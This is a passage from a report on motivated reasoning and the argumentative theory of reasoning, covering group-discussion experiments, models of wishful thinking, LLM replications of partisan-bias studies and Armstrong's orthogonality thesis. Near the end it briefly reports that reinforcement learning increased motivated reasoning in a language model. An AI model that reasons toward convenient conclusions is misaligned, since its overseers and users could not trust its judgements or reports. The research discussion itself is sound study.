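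People also learned from discussion. The Swiss students later tried two new versions of the puzzle alone. One had no definite answer, so they could not get both right by always saying yes. Of the students, 39% got both right, although only 22% had solved the original puzzle alone. Children who had encountered the right answer in their group did about as well on new problems as children the experimenter had explained it to.

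Trouche, Sander and Mercier chose problems on which arguments were most likely to matter. They also left out people who had given the right answer for a wrong reason, since such people could hardly convince anyone by argument. Their results are therefore good evidence that people can follow a sound argument and ignore confidence, but not that they usually do. Aramovich and Larson (2013), who used similar problems, found that confidence influenced groups more than correctness did. One reason was that people who were the only ones in their group with the right answer tended to keep quiet if they were unsure of it.

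### Passing an argument on

If people accept an argument because they understand it, they should be able to use it to convince someone else. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested this with 226 first-year students in Lyon, in 12 classes of about 19. The students worked alone on the Linda problem or the bat-and-ball problem for a few minutes, writing down their answer at regular intervals. Students in six classes could then talk to their neighbours, while those in the other six could only look at their neighbours' answers.

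The right answer spread quickly in the classes that talked, even when only two students out of 14 had it at the start. The silent students improved no faster than they had while working alone. Seeing someone else's answer apparently helped little without the reason for it. One class that talked had nobody with the right answer at the start and never found it.

The researchers also passed arguments along chains of people online. Someone who had started with the wrong answer about Linda and changed their mind after reading an argument then wrote their own. The researchers gave this to a new person, and so on for eight rounds. Stories and other information usually lose detail when people pass them on, but the last arguments were about as convincing as the first. People seemed to work the argument out again. When the researchers gave people only a fragment, such as the remark that Linda's marital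 status did not matter, 22% of those who had been wrong changed their minds, compared with 50% after a complete argument. But 18 of the 26 people whom the fragment convinced then wrote a complete argument.

The chains show less about how ideas spread outside the laboratory, because the researchers chose a complete and correct argument to start each round. In one experiment, only about a third of the mistaken people who read a complete argument both changed their minds and wrote a complete argument of their own. At that rate, an argument would die out unless each person who understood it told about three others who had the wrong answer.

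Claidière and colleagues also tried telling people how a group of 50 others had answered. This did not help the right answer spread, and backing from an authority helped very little.

### Japan and Guatemala

Most of these participants were French, Swiss or American, and discussion might help them because their schools encourage debate. If the benefit comes from a capacity all people share, it should also appear where customs differ. Mercier and his colleagues have run experiments on argument with Japanese students and in Maya communities in Guatemala.

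In the Japanese study by Mercier, Deguchi and others, 20% of participants solved the card puzzle alone and 63% solved it in groups. Boku, Yama and Mercier later reported "robust improvements" after discussion in Japan. Castelain, Girotto and others (2016) reported that argument also improved reasoning in an indigenous Maya population.

These results suggest that people can benefit from argument without having grown up with Western habits of debate. They are weaker evidence that evolution shaped reasoning for argument, because people in every society have to settle disagreements and could learn to give and judge reasons that way. Mercier took part in all of these studies, so independent replications would still be useful.

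### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

The theory claims that people are less critical of their own arguments than of other people's. This is hard to test because people's own arguments usually differ from those of others. To get around this, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tricked people into judging their own arguments as if someone else had written them.

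They gave 237 Americans, recruited online, five short logic puzzles, each with one premise left unstated. For example, a puzzle might say that a hall contains chairs and that none of them is wooden, then ask what follows about the furniture in the hall. The unstated premise is that chairs are furniture. The right answer is that some of the furniture is not wooden, but it is tempting to answer that none of it is. Participants chose from five answers and explained their choice.

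The researchers then showed the participants the same puzzles again. For each one, they reminded the participant of her earlier answer, showed her a different answer with a reason that another participant had supposedly given, and let her change her mind. On one puzzle, they switched the two answers, presenting her real answer and reason as another participant's and telling her that the other answer was hers. The answer they falsely attributed to her was the right one if she had been wrong, and the most common wrong one if she had been right.

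Afterwards the researchers described the trick and asked people whether they had noticed it. In this experiment 53% said they had, although only about a third of these could say which puzzle it was. The main results come from the people who had not noticed, who presumably believed they were judging a stranger's argument. The researchers repeated the procedure with 174 new people.

| Share who rejected their own argument | First experiment | Second experiment |
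|---|---|---|
| Everyone who missed the switch | 56% | 58% |
| Those whose own answer had been wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Those whose own answer had been right | 41% | 43% |

More than half of these people rejected an argument they had thought good enough to write down a few minutes earlier. They also rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

The second experiment also measured how critical people are while they produce arguments. People first gave a quick, intuitive answer to each of five puzzles, then wrote a reason for it and could change the answer. On the puzzle that the researchers later used for the trick, only 23 of 164 people changed their answer, and people were about as likely to abandon a right answer (13%) as a wrong one (17%). The average score across the five puzzles was 2.9 both before and after people gave their reasons, so having to justify their answers did not help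 them find their mistakes.

People who missed the switch may have rejected the argument partly because they were attached to the answer they thought was theirs. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* describes a similar trick with estimates of life expectancy in different countries. The researchers told people that an arbitrary figure was their own earlier estimate, and presented their real estimate as someone else's advice. People gave more weight to the arbitrary figure, although neither number came with an argument. The same attachment would also explain why people in the logic experiments rejected more than 40% of their own sound arguments.

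Loyalty can also make people look like better judges than they are. In the first experiment, 41% of those who missed the switch had originally given the right answer, and 62% ended with it. But most had started with a wrong answer, and the researchers had presented the right one to them as their own. If people had rejected good and bad arguments equally often, 56% of the time, the share with the right answer would still have risen to about 51%, so the switch itself accounted for around half of the improvement.

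Loyalty does not explain why people rejected bad arguments about 25 percentage points more often than good ones. They may have seen the flaws in the bad arguments, but they also had the right answer in front of them, presented as their own, and some may have recognised that it was right without examining the argument against it. People who had solved the puzzle were also more likely to notice the trick than those who had not (64% against 41% in the first experiment), so those who remained were weaker at such puzzles than the whole group.

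The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that people accept their own weak arguments, but less good evidence that they judge strangers' arguments well. Better evidence for the second claim is the 35 cases in which Parisian students kept a right answer after reading a reason for a wrong one, since nobody had misled these students about what they thought.

### When everyone already agrees

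If people mostly look for reasons on their own side, a group whose members all agree will hear few reasons against its view. Social psychologists have found that discussion among like-minded people often makes their views more extreme, an effect called group polarization.

This could happen even if every argument is a good one. Suppose, for example, that there are five good arguments on each side of a question. Four friends favour the same side, and each knows three arguments for it and one against, distributed at random. If they mention only the arguments for their shared view, each will end up knowing, on average, nearly all five of those but still only one against. They will have more reason to be confident and nothing to make them suspect that they have missed anything.

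If the friends had also mentioned the arguments against, each would know roughly three of those and roughly two more in favour, the same gap as before anyone spoke. Now suppose that two of the four take the other side and everyone still argues only for their own side. Each person will end up knowing roughly four arguments on each side. The friends are as biased as they were when all four agreed and mentioned only arguments in favour, but now their biases roughly cancel out.

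Groups without a dissenter did badly on the puzzles too. Among students and children, groups without a solver found the right answer in 12 of 48 cases, compared with 33 of 39 for groups with one. Three of the 12 were student groups that solved the puzzle about Linda after starting out agreed on the wrong answer. So agreement does not always stop a group from correcting itself, at least when it has a problem to solve and nothing to defend.

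In a later chapter on argument as collaborative reasoning, Moshman accepts that groups can also be less rational than their members. He thinks a group's rationality depends on its size, its circumstances, how it functions, and whether people respect both reasons and each other.

### Questions that no argument can settle

On most of the puzzles in these experiments, a person who has understood the answer can prove it to anyone who accepts the premises. Few political or moral claims can be proved this way. Even with puzzles, discussion can fail when people lack the concepts they need. Levin and Druyan (1993) gave schoolchildren a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and the speed of rotation, and the children did worse after discussing it. Trouche, Sander and Mercier reply that, given what the children knew, the arguments for the wrong answer may have been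 better. This reply defends the children's ability to judge arguments, but it also implies that people who judge arguments well can talk each other into a mistake.

Stanovich and West (1999) gave people arguments for and against the standard answers to various reasoning problems. The arguments for the standard answer were more convincing on most problems, but not on ones like the green cab problem. Experts have long disagreed about some of these exceptions.

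People also have to take many claims on trust because they cannot check the evidence. In *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (2019), Mercier and others gave people in the United States and Japan a perceptual task. When people saw for themselves that they should defer to an expert, most adopted the expert's answer. But when they tried to pass it on, only a minority mentioned the expertise that had convinced them. People who only read a description of the expert's competence deferred less often. A belief that depends on expertise seems to spread less easily than the answer to a puzzle, because people tend to leave out the reason for believing it.

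Hearing the other side may not be enough either, since the international debaters' beliefs were not clearly closer together after their debates. But the debaters were trying to win, and unlike the puzzle groups, they had not been asked to agree on an answer. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what happens when people who sincerely disagree try to settle a question together.

### Reasoning for exchange, or the benefit of a check

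A second person can often spot a mistake that the first has missed, whatever reasoning evolved for. If an accountant adds up a column wrongly twice and a colleague notices the error at once, that doesn't show that arithmetic is meant to be done in pairs. Some philosophers hold that reasoning evolved to improve people's knowledge by letting them share the search for arguments and catch each other's errors. The success of groups fits this view as well as it fits the argumentative theory.

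People who fail alone often need little help, which gives the argumentative theory more specific support. About four in ten people who got the Linda problem wrong changed their minds after reading a sentence or two. Most of them were already able to follow the right argument but had not looked for it. If reasoning were mainly for private inquiry, we would expect people to use that ability to check their own first answer.

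But they may have had a good reason not to make the effort. Suppose someone is 80% sure of her answer to a question with two possible answers. If she learns that an equally reliable person chose the other one, she should be only 50% sure. It now makes sense for her to spend more time checking, even if she cares only about being right. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues note that people also examine a stranger's argument only superficially when they agree with its conclusion. So people may think harder because they disagree, not because the argument is someone else's.

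If people reasoned badly alone only to save effort, paying them for the right answer or warning them that they might be biased should help a lot. But money does little for people solving the card puzzle, and a warning did nothing for the negotiators in the lawsuit experiment. This favours the argumentative theory, though money may also fail when people don't suspect that their answer could be wrong.

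The negotiators did much better when they had to list the weaknesses in their own case. People can therefore come up with some of the opposing arguments themselves, but they seldom do unless asked.

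## What kind of mechanism would reason this way?

Kunda gave a verbal account of a biased search of memory, but did not specify what drives the search or what makes it stop. More recent researchers have built explicit models of how a wish could change a belief. The models differ mainly in whether the wish affects which evidence a person looks at, how she adds it up, or whether she accepts the conclusion it points to.

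### Choosing what to learn from

In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks why wishful thinking isn't much worse than it is. If people simply believed whatever was pleasant, someone might spend all day opening her wallet, expecting to find it full of cash. Byrnes explains why nobody does this by dividing the brain into two parts that learn differently. A predictor constantly guesses what the person will sense next and corrects itself when it is wrong. A chooser learns from reward and controls what the person does and pays attention to. The predictor gets no reward for a pleasant guess, so seeing an empty wallet convinces her that it is empty.

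But the chooser decides where she looks, what she reads and whom she talks to, so it also selects what the predictor learns from. Byrnes imagines wanting to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He could not make himself believe it by an effort of will, but he could search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top fifty, and avoid thinking about what he was doing. The predictor would learn from these stories, all of which could be true, as it learns from everything else, and he would end up with a strong and sincere belief.

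The chooser also directs thoughts. Byrnes uses "valence" for how appealing a thought is, and holds that people tend to continue appealing thoughts and drop unappealing ones. In his example, someone wants to eat a coconut but doesn't know how to open it. She keeps the ending "and then the coconut is open" in mind and searches for beginnings that would plausibly lead to it. This may take a while, but she continues because the appealing ending stays in mind and makes every thought along the way appealing too.

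Now suppose she has designed a widget and wants to find out how it might fail. She has to hold in mind "and then the widget fails" and search for plausible beginnings in the same way. Failure would be embarrassing and mean a lot of extra work, so every thought along the way is unpleasant. She will probably not start, or will stop at the first excuse, though the two searches may be equally difficult. Byrnes thinks this is why companies often give the job of attacking a plan to a separate "red team", whose members want it to fail.

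Byrnes assumes that the appeal of a thought is roughly the sum of the appeal of its parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the open coconut has an appeal of 3 and the effort of thinking has −1. The total is 2, so the search continues. If the failed widget has an appeal of −3, the total is −4 and the search stops. But if the designer takes pride in testing her own work, and that pride adds 5, the total becomes 1 and she keeps looking. Byrnes's advice follows from the same sum. People can make it less painful to be wrong, for example by not building their identity around a belief, and they can learn to admire the habit of looking for their own mistakes.

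This model fits several findings about assigned goals. The business students could list the weaknesses in their own side of the lawsuit when asked, but few people do so unprompted. The students who disliked a claim about their own group found the card that could refute it. The model may also explain why paying people for the right answer to the card puzzle helps so little. The money makes being right more attractive, but it gives someone who already thinks she is right no reason to find the thought that her answer is wrong any more attractive. However, people also favour confirming cases when they have no stake in the answer, as in the job-suitability experiment that Kunda discussed, and a model based on appeal does not obviously explain that.

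Byrnes thinks experience removes the bias where mistakes hurt quickly. Most people are quite objective about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. Wrong beliefs about politics rarely hurt the believer directly, so experience doesn't teach her to check them.

Byrnes also discusses a counterexample to his own model. A parent whose child is late home thinks of one disaster after another, although the parent wants none of them to happen. He attributes this to involuntary attention. A bad itch makes it hard to think about anything else, and he thinks that anxiety similarly forces thoughts back to its supposed causes. So people can search hard for unwelcome possibilities, but mostly when they are anxious.

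Feelings also affect the predictor to some extent. Byrnes counts valence among the senses, like hunger or pain, so the predictor uses it when sorting the world into categories. Some words openly include a feeling, as "pest" includes dislike, while others do so covertly, as when someone who is fond of religion decides that a group she dislikes isn't really a religion. Her wishes have then affected her belief without affecting which facts she has seen. Byrnes offers all this as a theory, and he calls the coconut account only one way the process might unfold.

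### Adding up evidence unequally

Evidence-accumulation models describe how people make a quick choice between two answers. The person keeps a running total, which noisy evidence pushes up or down, and answers when the total reaches an upper or a lower boundary. The usual version, the drift-diffusion model, is

$$dx=(v+b)\,dt+s\,dW$$

Here $x$ is the running total, $v$ is the average pull of the evidence, $b$ is a constant push that doesn't depend on the evidence, and $s\,dW$ is random noise. If the boundaries are at 0 and $a$, the total starts at $za$, so $z=0.5$ is halfway between them. A wish could affect the process by moving the starting point $z$ towards the answer the person wants, or by changing the drift, the rate at which the total moves.

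A head start and a biased weighting would have different effects over time. Suppose someone needs a lead of five items to decide. If she begins with a head start of half an item, her lead is still half an item after twenty evenly mixed items, and more evidence will usually correct a mistake. If she instead counts each welcome item as 1.1 and each unwelcome one as 1, twenty evenly mixed items give her a lead of one, and a hundred give her a lead of five, so she reaches the conclusion she wanted from evidence that favoured neither side.

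Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, tested both possibilities with a game. Players watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt and judged whether they came from a television factory, where 60% of the items were televisions, or a telephone factory, where 60% were telephones. They could watch for as long as they liked, and they gained points for a right answer and lost points for a wrong one. The researchers also randomly assigned each player an "investment" in one type of factory. Players gained points when visiting that type and lost points when visiting the other, whatever answer they gave.

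This design avoids the difficulty with Ditto and Lopez's saliva test, where students had good reason to expect that they were healthy. Here players knew that the game chose between the two factories at random, with equal odds. A player had reason to hope that she was in her own factory but no reason to expect it, and she gained nothing by saying so when it was false.

The 84 players nevertheless judged that they were in the desirable factory 53.7% of the time, more often than they really were. They mistook an undesirable factory for a desirable one in 31% of cases, and made the opposite mistake in 25%. They also looked at fewer items and had weaker evidence when they concluded that a factory was desirable. A second study with 92 people gave the same results.

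To find out how the wish acted, Gesiarz and colleagues fitted six versions of the model. The version that fitted best let the wish affect both the starting point and the drift, which it described as

$$v=\beta_0+\beta_1E+\beta_2D$$

where $E$ measures how strongly the items on the belt favoured the factory the player was really in, and $D$ is 1 if that factory was the desirable one and 0 if it was not. The starting point was 0.512, barely above the neutral 0.5. The estimate of $\beta_2$ was 0.096, so the total moved faster towards the truth when the truth was welcome. Of the players, 62% had a starting point biased towards the desirable answer, and 87% had a biased drift.

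Gesiarz and colleagues infer that people give welcome evidence more weight. Extra weight on each welcome item would produce a constant like $\beta_2$, because it adds the same amount to the difference between the two factories whatever the mix of items. But we can't tell from the model why the weight is higher. Gesiarz and colleagues suggest that players might attend more to the items they hope for, or remember them for longer. If so, this could be Byrnes's chooser operating within fractions of a second.

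Leong and others (2019) had found a similar pattern with pictures that blended a face with a scene. People were paid to judge correctly which was stronger, but also had a reason to hope for one of the two. They reported the one they hoped for more often than they should have. Leong and others also used a drift-diffusion model, and took the change in the drift as a sign that the wish had altered what people saw, not only what they were inclined to answer.

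Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, dispute that reading. In one experiment, 20 people followed two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and reported which had moved faster. The eyes follow a dot at the speed a person perceives, so the researchers could compare what people reported with what they apparently saw. Without a special incentive, the two agreed closely. Then the researchers paid some people ten cents for a correct answer of "the first" and one cent for a correct answer of "the second", and reversed the amounts for the others. The reports shifted towards the better-paid answer by 1.75 on the researchers' measure, while the eye movements shifted by 0.04, which was indistinguishable from zero.

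Wolf and colleagues think that earlier results with pictures blending a face and a house came from where people looked. People looked at different places depending on whether they were asked to see the face or the house, although nobody had mentioned eye movements. When the researchers made people look between the eyes, the face seemed as strong as the house in a picture that was only 43% face. When people had to look at a feature of the house, the picture had to be 49% face. So a wish can change what a person sees by moving her eyes, which is the loophole in Byrnes's model.

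These experiments were small and concerned perception, so they do not show that wishes have no effect on other beliefs. The televisions and telephones on the conveyor belt were also easy to recognise wherever a player looked. They do show, however, that the drift is not a reliable sign of altered perception. Wolf and colleagues point out that an inclination to give one answer can produce the same change in drift if it grows while the person is deciding. In *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation*, people shifted their bias as the task required, and modelling traced the shift to how they accumulated evidence.

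A biased drift isn't a sign of a wish either, because expectations can produce one too. In all three experiments in *Action Biases Perceptual Decisions Toward Expected Outcomes*, people's judgements leaned towards what they expected their own actions to cause, and a biased drift explained this better than a biased starting point did. The evidence for a wish in the factory game therefore comes from the random assignment of investments, not from the fitted model.

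Fear can also reverse the direction of the bias. According to *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, people who felt threatened needed less evidence to conclude that they were in the undesirable factory, and their drift towards that conclusion was greater. These players resemble Byrnes's anxious parent, and it is hard to describe them as believing what they wanted to believe.

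### Belief as a decision

A wish might also affect only the final decision to believe, and not how the evidence is weighed. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, proposes that people unconsciously use Bayes' rule to work out how probable a claim is, then unconsciously decide whether to believe it based on that probability and the value of accepting it. He compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the reward is infinite if God exists. Pascal recommended choosing beliefs this way, whereas Rigoli suggests that people already do so without noticing.

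In his example, a person's evidence gives a claim $X$ a probability of 0.2. Accepting $X$ is worth 10 to her if it is true and 2 if it is false. The expected value of accepting it is

$$0.2\times 10+0.8\times 2=3.6$$

If accepting the rival claim has an expected value of 2, she accepts $X$, even though she has unconsciously judged the rival four times as probable. Only the accepted claim becomes conscious, so it seems true to her. Rigoli takes the difference between the two expected values, here 1.6, as her confidence.

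A wish for accuracy can be modeled in the same way, as an extra value for accepting whichever claim is true. Suppose this bonus is 10. $X$ has a 0.2 probability of being true, so the expected value of accepting it rises by 2, to 5.6. The rival has a 0.8 probability, so the expected value of accepting it rises by 8, from 2 to 10, and she now believes the rival. Any bonus above about 2.7 would change her mind, though her evidence has stayed the same.

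Rigoli also has to explain why nobody could be bribed into believing something absurd. If the value of a belief had no upper limit, a billion dollars would make people believe that Vladimir Putin is the president of the United States. He therefore assumes that value levels off as payoffs grow, so no payoff can outweigh very strong evidence.

In this model, hoping that a claim is true doesn't affect whether a person believes it. Suppose a woman has a lottery ticket with a 0.2 chance of winning a prize worth 100. If the ticket has won, she gets the money whatever she believes. The prize therefore adds 20 to the expected value of believing that she has won and 20 to the expected value of believing that she has lost, so it can't affect which she believes. A wish matters only if it changes what the person gets from the belief itself. For example, someone whose friends mock people who worry about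 climate change will face ridicule for worrying about it, even if she is right.

Rigoli regards this as an advantage, because reviews have found mixed evidence that people judge events more likely when they are desirable. He finds better support for the idea that people's estimates depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In a study by Harris and others (2009), people read about a child who picked and ate apples in an orchard where some were deadly, and estimated how likely he was to pick a deadly one. They gave higher estimates if the child's father could put up a fence. But they may have been giving advice more than stating a belief, since it makes sense to exaggerate a danger to someone who can prevent it.

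The experiment with the moving dots has the same ambiguity. Someone paid ten cents for correctly answering "first" and one cent for correctly answering "second" earns more on average by answering "first" unless she is at least 91% sure that the second dot was faster. So people's reports leaned toward the better-paid answer, as they should under Rigoli's formula, while their eye movements remained unbiased. This matches his picture of a fair estimate followed by a decision about value, except that people may have been deciding only what to say.

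The factory game is harder for Rigoli to explain. Players received the investment points whatever they answered, so those points should have cancelled out like the lottery prize, but the players were still biased. Gesiarz and colleagues speculate that a pleasant belief is valuable in itself, and Rigoli's formula could include that value as a bonus for accepting the belief. With enough such bonuses, however, the formula could fit almost any result, unless researchers can independently measure how much someone values a belief.

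Rigoli accepts that his model is flexible enough to be partly a "just-so story", but he derives some risky predictions from it. One concerns the backfire effect, in which people hold a view more strongly after hearing the case against it. Researchers disagree about how often, or even whether, this happens. Rigoli predicts that it occurs only when people dislike the speaker, grows with their dislike, and doesn't depend on how reliable they think the speaker is. He also predicts that when a disliked speaker praises a view people already hold, they become less attached to it.

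### When the wish arrives

These mechanisms should respond differently if people learn which conclusion to wish for only after they have seen the evidence.

| Where the wish acts | Effect of a wish that arrives late |
|---|---|
| On what people look at and think about (Byrnes) | None on what they have already taken in, but it can bias what they recall from then on |
| On how they add up evidence (Gesiarz and colleagues) | None on evidence they have already added up |
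| On whether they accept the conclusion (Rigoli) | As large as if the wish had been there from the start |

Little and Nunnari's second experiment comes close to this test. The gap between people assigned to opposite sides was about 5 points wider when they knew their side before reading. A decision about value made at the end would produce the same gap whether people learned their side before or after reading, so it cannot explain the extra 5 points. It could explain the rest of the gap, but so could a biased search for arguments while people prepared their case. Rigoli allows that wishes can also affect which information people seek, and with that addition his model is compatible with the whole result.

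Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer, in *Toward A Cognitive Science Of Beliefs*, suspect that many irrational-looking beliefs result from limits on memory and computation rather than from a biased process. Storing a conclusion is often quicker than working it out again, and people may then forget their reasons for it. If one of those reasons later turns out to be false, the conclusion can survive because they no longer connect the two. An observer might suspect wishful thinking when the person has only forgotten why she reached the conclusion.

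This cannot explain the factory game, because a player had no stored beliefs about which factory she was in. But it suggests how a brief wish could have a lasting effect. A debater who judges the facts in his side's favour on Saturday may remember the judgement on Sunday without remembering that he was trying to win when he made it. Most of the effect on the online debaters' beliefs remained on the second day.

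### Does it take a social history?

None of these mechanisms requires a species that argues. Byrnes's needs a predictor and a chooser trained by reward, and players of the factory game had nobody to persuade. Even simpler tasks produce a similar bias. In a typical one, a person repeatedly chooses between two symbols and learns each time whether the one she chose has paid out. Researchers describe her learning with the rule

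$$V\leftarrow V+\alpha\,(r-V)$$

where $V$ is her estimate of what a symbol is worth, $r$ is the latest payment, and $\alpha$, the learning rate, is how far she moves towards it.

In their review of such studies, Palminteri and Lebreton report that $\alpha$ is generally larger when the payment is better than expected than when it is worse. The difference makes people too optimistic about what they have chosen. Suppose a symbol pays 1 on half of the trials and nothing on the rest. If a person's learning rate is 0.3 after good news and 0.1 after bad, her estimate of the average payment will hover around 0.75, when the true average is 0.5. When people also find out what the symbol they rejected would have paid, they learn more from bad news about that symbol than from good. So the bias seems to favour their own choice, much as myside bias favours a person's own opinion.

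Researchers have found the same asymmetry in other animals, which don't exchange reasons. Mercier and Sperber could answer that their theory is about reasoning, and that learning the value of a symbol isn't reasoning in their sense. But if minds already favour their own choices before any reasoning begins, the history of argument may not be needed to explain why people search for reasons one-sidedly. Byrnes's mechanism could even explain why people are stricter with other people's arguments than with their own. Finding a flaw in one's own argument is unpleasant, while finding one in a stranger's isn't. When Trouche and colleagues secretly switched the labels on the arguments, they also switched which flaws were unpleasant to find.

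The argumentative theory has a clearer advantage in explaining why discussion helps. Rigoli predicts that groups will reach accurate conclusions only if their members strongly want to be impartial, while Mercier and Sperber's explanation relies on people being good judges of each other's reasons. The puzzle groups did very well, but their members had little reason to prefer one answer, except that they had already given it, so these experiments don't decide between the two explanations.

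Language models offer a different comparison, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it argument, without having lived among people. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments with ten models from five families. One was the study in which people judged an energy law after hearing which party had endorsed it. The others covered topics such as fracking, oil drilling and tax cuts. The models received the same information, instructions and questions as the original participants. They were "base" models in the sense that nobody had assigned them a persona, such as a party or a profession.

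The models did not show the human pattern. The researchers compared the average answers of models and people across the conditions of each experiment, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Of the 22 correlations they could calculate for support for the policies, only three were statistically significant, and the largest was 0.53. The models' opinions also followed their own ratings of the arguments less closely than people's opinions did.

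Only three of the ten models answered often enough for comparison in all four experiments. Most of the models were small, and the test studies were published between 2013 and 2016, so some models may have encountered them in training. It is also unclear what could motivate a model without a persona. An instruction to justify her party affiliation reminds a Republican of a loyalty she already has, but a model may have no such loyalty. Pate and colleagues gave some models demographic descriptions in one experiment and still did not find the human pattern, although they cite other work in which models with personas showed something like it.

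So a language model can learn from much human argument without reasoning as partisans do when experimenters remind them of their loyalties. Byrnes locates the bias in the part of the mind that learns from reward. Consistent with this, Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that reinforcement learning increased motivated reasoning in a language model.

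## Does biased reasoning show that there is no goal-neutral engine?

Some models of motivated reasoning include an unbiased part of the mind, such as the predictor in Byrnes's model or the Bayesian first stage in Rigoli's. If either model is right, a person can have biased beliefs while part of her reasoning stays neutral between goals.

Few writers have argued directly from motivated reasoning to a conclusion about general-purpose search. Wentworth inferred a general capacity for search from the variety of jobs people take on, but he did not discuss wishful belief. Mercier and Sperber used bias as evidence about what reasoning is for, but thought that planning might be a separate ability. The argument below and any replies not credited to a particular writer are therefore this report's own, based on their work and on the experiments.

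### The argument from bias

1. If people reason with a goal-neutral engine, giving someone a new goal changes only what her reasoning aims at. It does not change what she believes on the same evidence, or how well she handles questions of equal difficulty.
2. Giving people new goals changes both.
3. So people do not reason with a goal-neutral engine.

The argument does not count against neutrality of aim. A debater's beliefs can shift towards her assigned side only if she has adopted the goal of arguing for it, so the experiments that reveal bias also show how easily people adopt goals. People adopt these goals for some further purpose, such as winning or earning money. The experimenters did not try to change what anyone wanted for its own sake.

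The argument does best against neutrality of belief. Experimenters assigned sides to debaters and investments to players of the factory game at random, and both groups came to lean towards what they had reason to hope for. The shifts were modest, but premise 1 does not allow for any. A defender can still ask what counts as the engine. Suppose $E$ is all the evidence a person could consult, $S_u(E)$ is the part that she actually looks at or remembers when her goals are $u$, and $f$ is her rule for turning evidence into belief. Then her beliefs are

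$$p_u=f(S_u(E))$$

If her wishes affect only the selection $S_u$, her beliefs vary with her goals even though $f$ is the same for everyone. Premise 1 is then true of the whole process but false of $f$.

This defence is correct, but it establishes little. Much of what people call reasoning is deciding what to look up and thinking of considerations. If we move every biased step out of the engine, whatever remains will be neutral by definition. The defence is only interesting if $f$ is a substantial part of reasoning and researchers can identify it separately. Sommer and others make a claim of this kind when they suggest that people revise their beliefs fairly once they have judged the evidence.

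The main evidence against neutrality of skill comes from Wason's card puzzle, where students did much better when they wanted to refute the rule. A defender can reply that everyone had the same capacity and some people did not use it, as the business students' lists of weaknesses suggest. Premise 1 may therefore confuse how well someone could reason towards a goal with how well she does. But neutrality of skill is a claim about how well people do reason, and paying them hardly improves their answers to this puzzle. The defender is left with a claim about an ability that people have and often fail to use.

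### Bias as a use of general-purpose search

A better reply is that motivated reasoning requires the kind of goal-neutral engine it is supposed to rule out. On Kunda's account, someone who wants to believe a conclusion searches her memory for a case that supports it. If she had wanted the opposite conclusion, she would have used the same process to search for a case supporting that one. This is close to what Wentworth means by retargetable search, since only the target changes.

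The online essay *Backchaining causes wishful thinking* proposes that wishful thinking may come from adapting an old cognitive mechanism to new content. Backchaining means working back from an outcome to what would produce it, as in Byrnes's example of the coconut. This makes sense when someone is choosing what to do. But if she uses it to estimate the value of her house, she starts from the price she wants and looks for sales that would justify it. The search itself works as it should, but she is using a method for making something true to judge whether it is true.

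On this view we should expect a reasoner with a powerful general search process to be prone to wishful thinking, unless something stops the process from working on questions of fact. Bias would then be some evidence, though weak, for general-purpose search.

The weakness of this reply is that the target in every example is support for some conclusion. A process that can find support for any conclusion may still be unable to do anything else. Mercier and Sperber's reasoning mechanism, for instance, works on any subject but handles only the relation between reasons and conclusions. The examples would show general-purpose search only if the same process could also find out whether a conclusion is true, or find housing for 13 people. People can do both to some extent, but we don't know whether they use one process or several.

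### What Armstrong's thesis claims

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible, so it can be true even if every human is biased. The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong defended a restricted version of it in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He thought Bostrom's thesis was false if taken literally, and excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, as well as goals so complicated that the agent needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is. He claimed that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal, but did not try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense".

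Armstrong argued that anyone who thinks no efficient agent could pursue some goal $G$ must also accept that a human society with plenty of resources and a strong desire for $G$ could not achieve it. He thought this contradicted everything we know about human nature. Individual bias does not weaken this argument much, because a society can have some members check the others' proposals for mistakes.

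Armstrong considered agents far more capable than people. He argued that his opponents must deny that anyone could build an oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of different actions. Someone could connect an oracle to an agent with goal $G$, which would ask it what each action would lead to and choose the action that best served $G$. His opponents must therefore think that a system able to make such predictions for one goal would lose the ability if its goal changed.

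Something a little like this happens to people. Law students who had argued for one side made predictions that favoured it, so a lawyer predicts her own case somewhat less accurately. But Armstrong's opponents would need to show that the ability to predict disappears. The human evidence suggests that goals can distort prediction, and it gives no reason to think that every possible mind has this fault.

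This leaves the question about people open, but Armstrong also used human examples to show how varied an agent's goals could be. Someone with a gun to her head will put great effort into whatever the gunman demands, and Armstrong noted that the gun does not change her intelligence or ability. People also do things for pay that they would not otherwise want to do, such as writing emotional press releases they disagree with. He used these cases to argue that people's instrumental goals, which are means to something else, vary much more than their final goals.

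These are good examples of neutrality of aim. They are less convincing about ability, because Armstrong did not measure how well threatened people reason, and players of the factory game who felt threatened reached unwelcome conclusions on weaker evidence. He added that a humanlike agent would quickly absorb the goals imposed on it, as some hostages come to side with their captors. If so, giving a person a goal changes her values as well as her immediate aim. An hour of arguing left the debaters' values mostly unchanged, but ten years in a job might change them.

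### Which goal is in force?

Experimenters can't make sure that participants adopt the goal they are given. Suppose a student has to find out whether a policy works but mainly wants her supervisor's approval. If she reasons perfectly in pursuit of approval, she will conclude what her supervisor hopes to hear. A researcher who assumed she wanted the truth would call her biased, although she reasoned well towards her actual goal.

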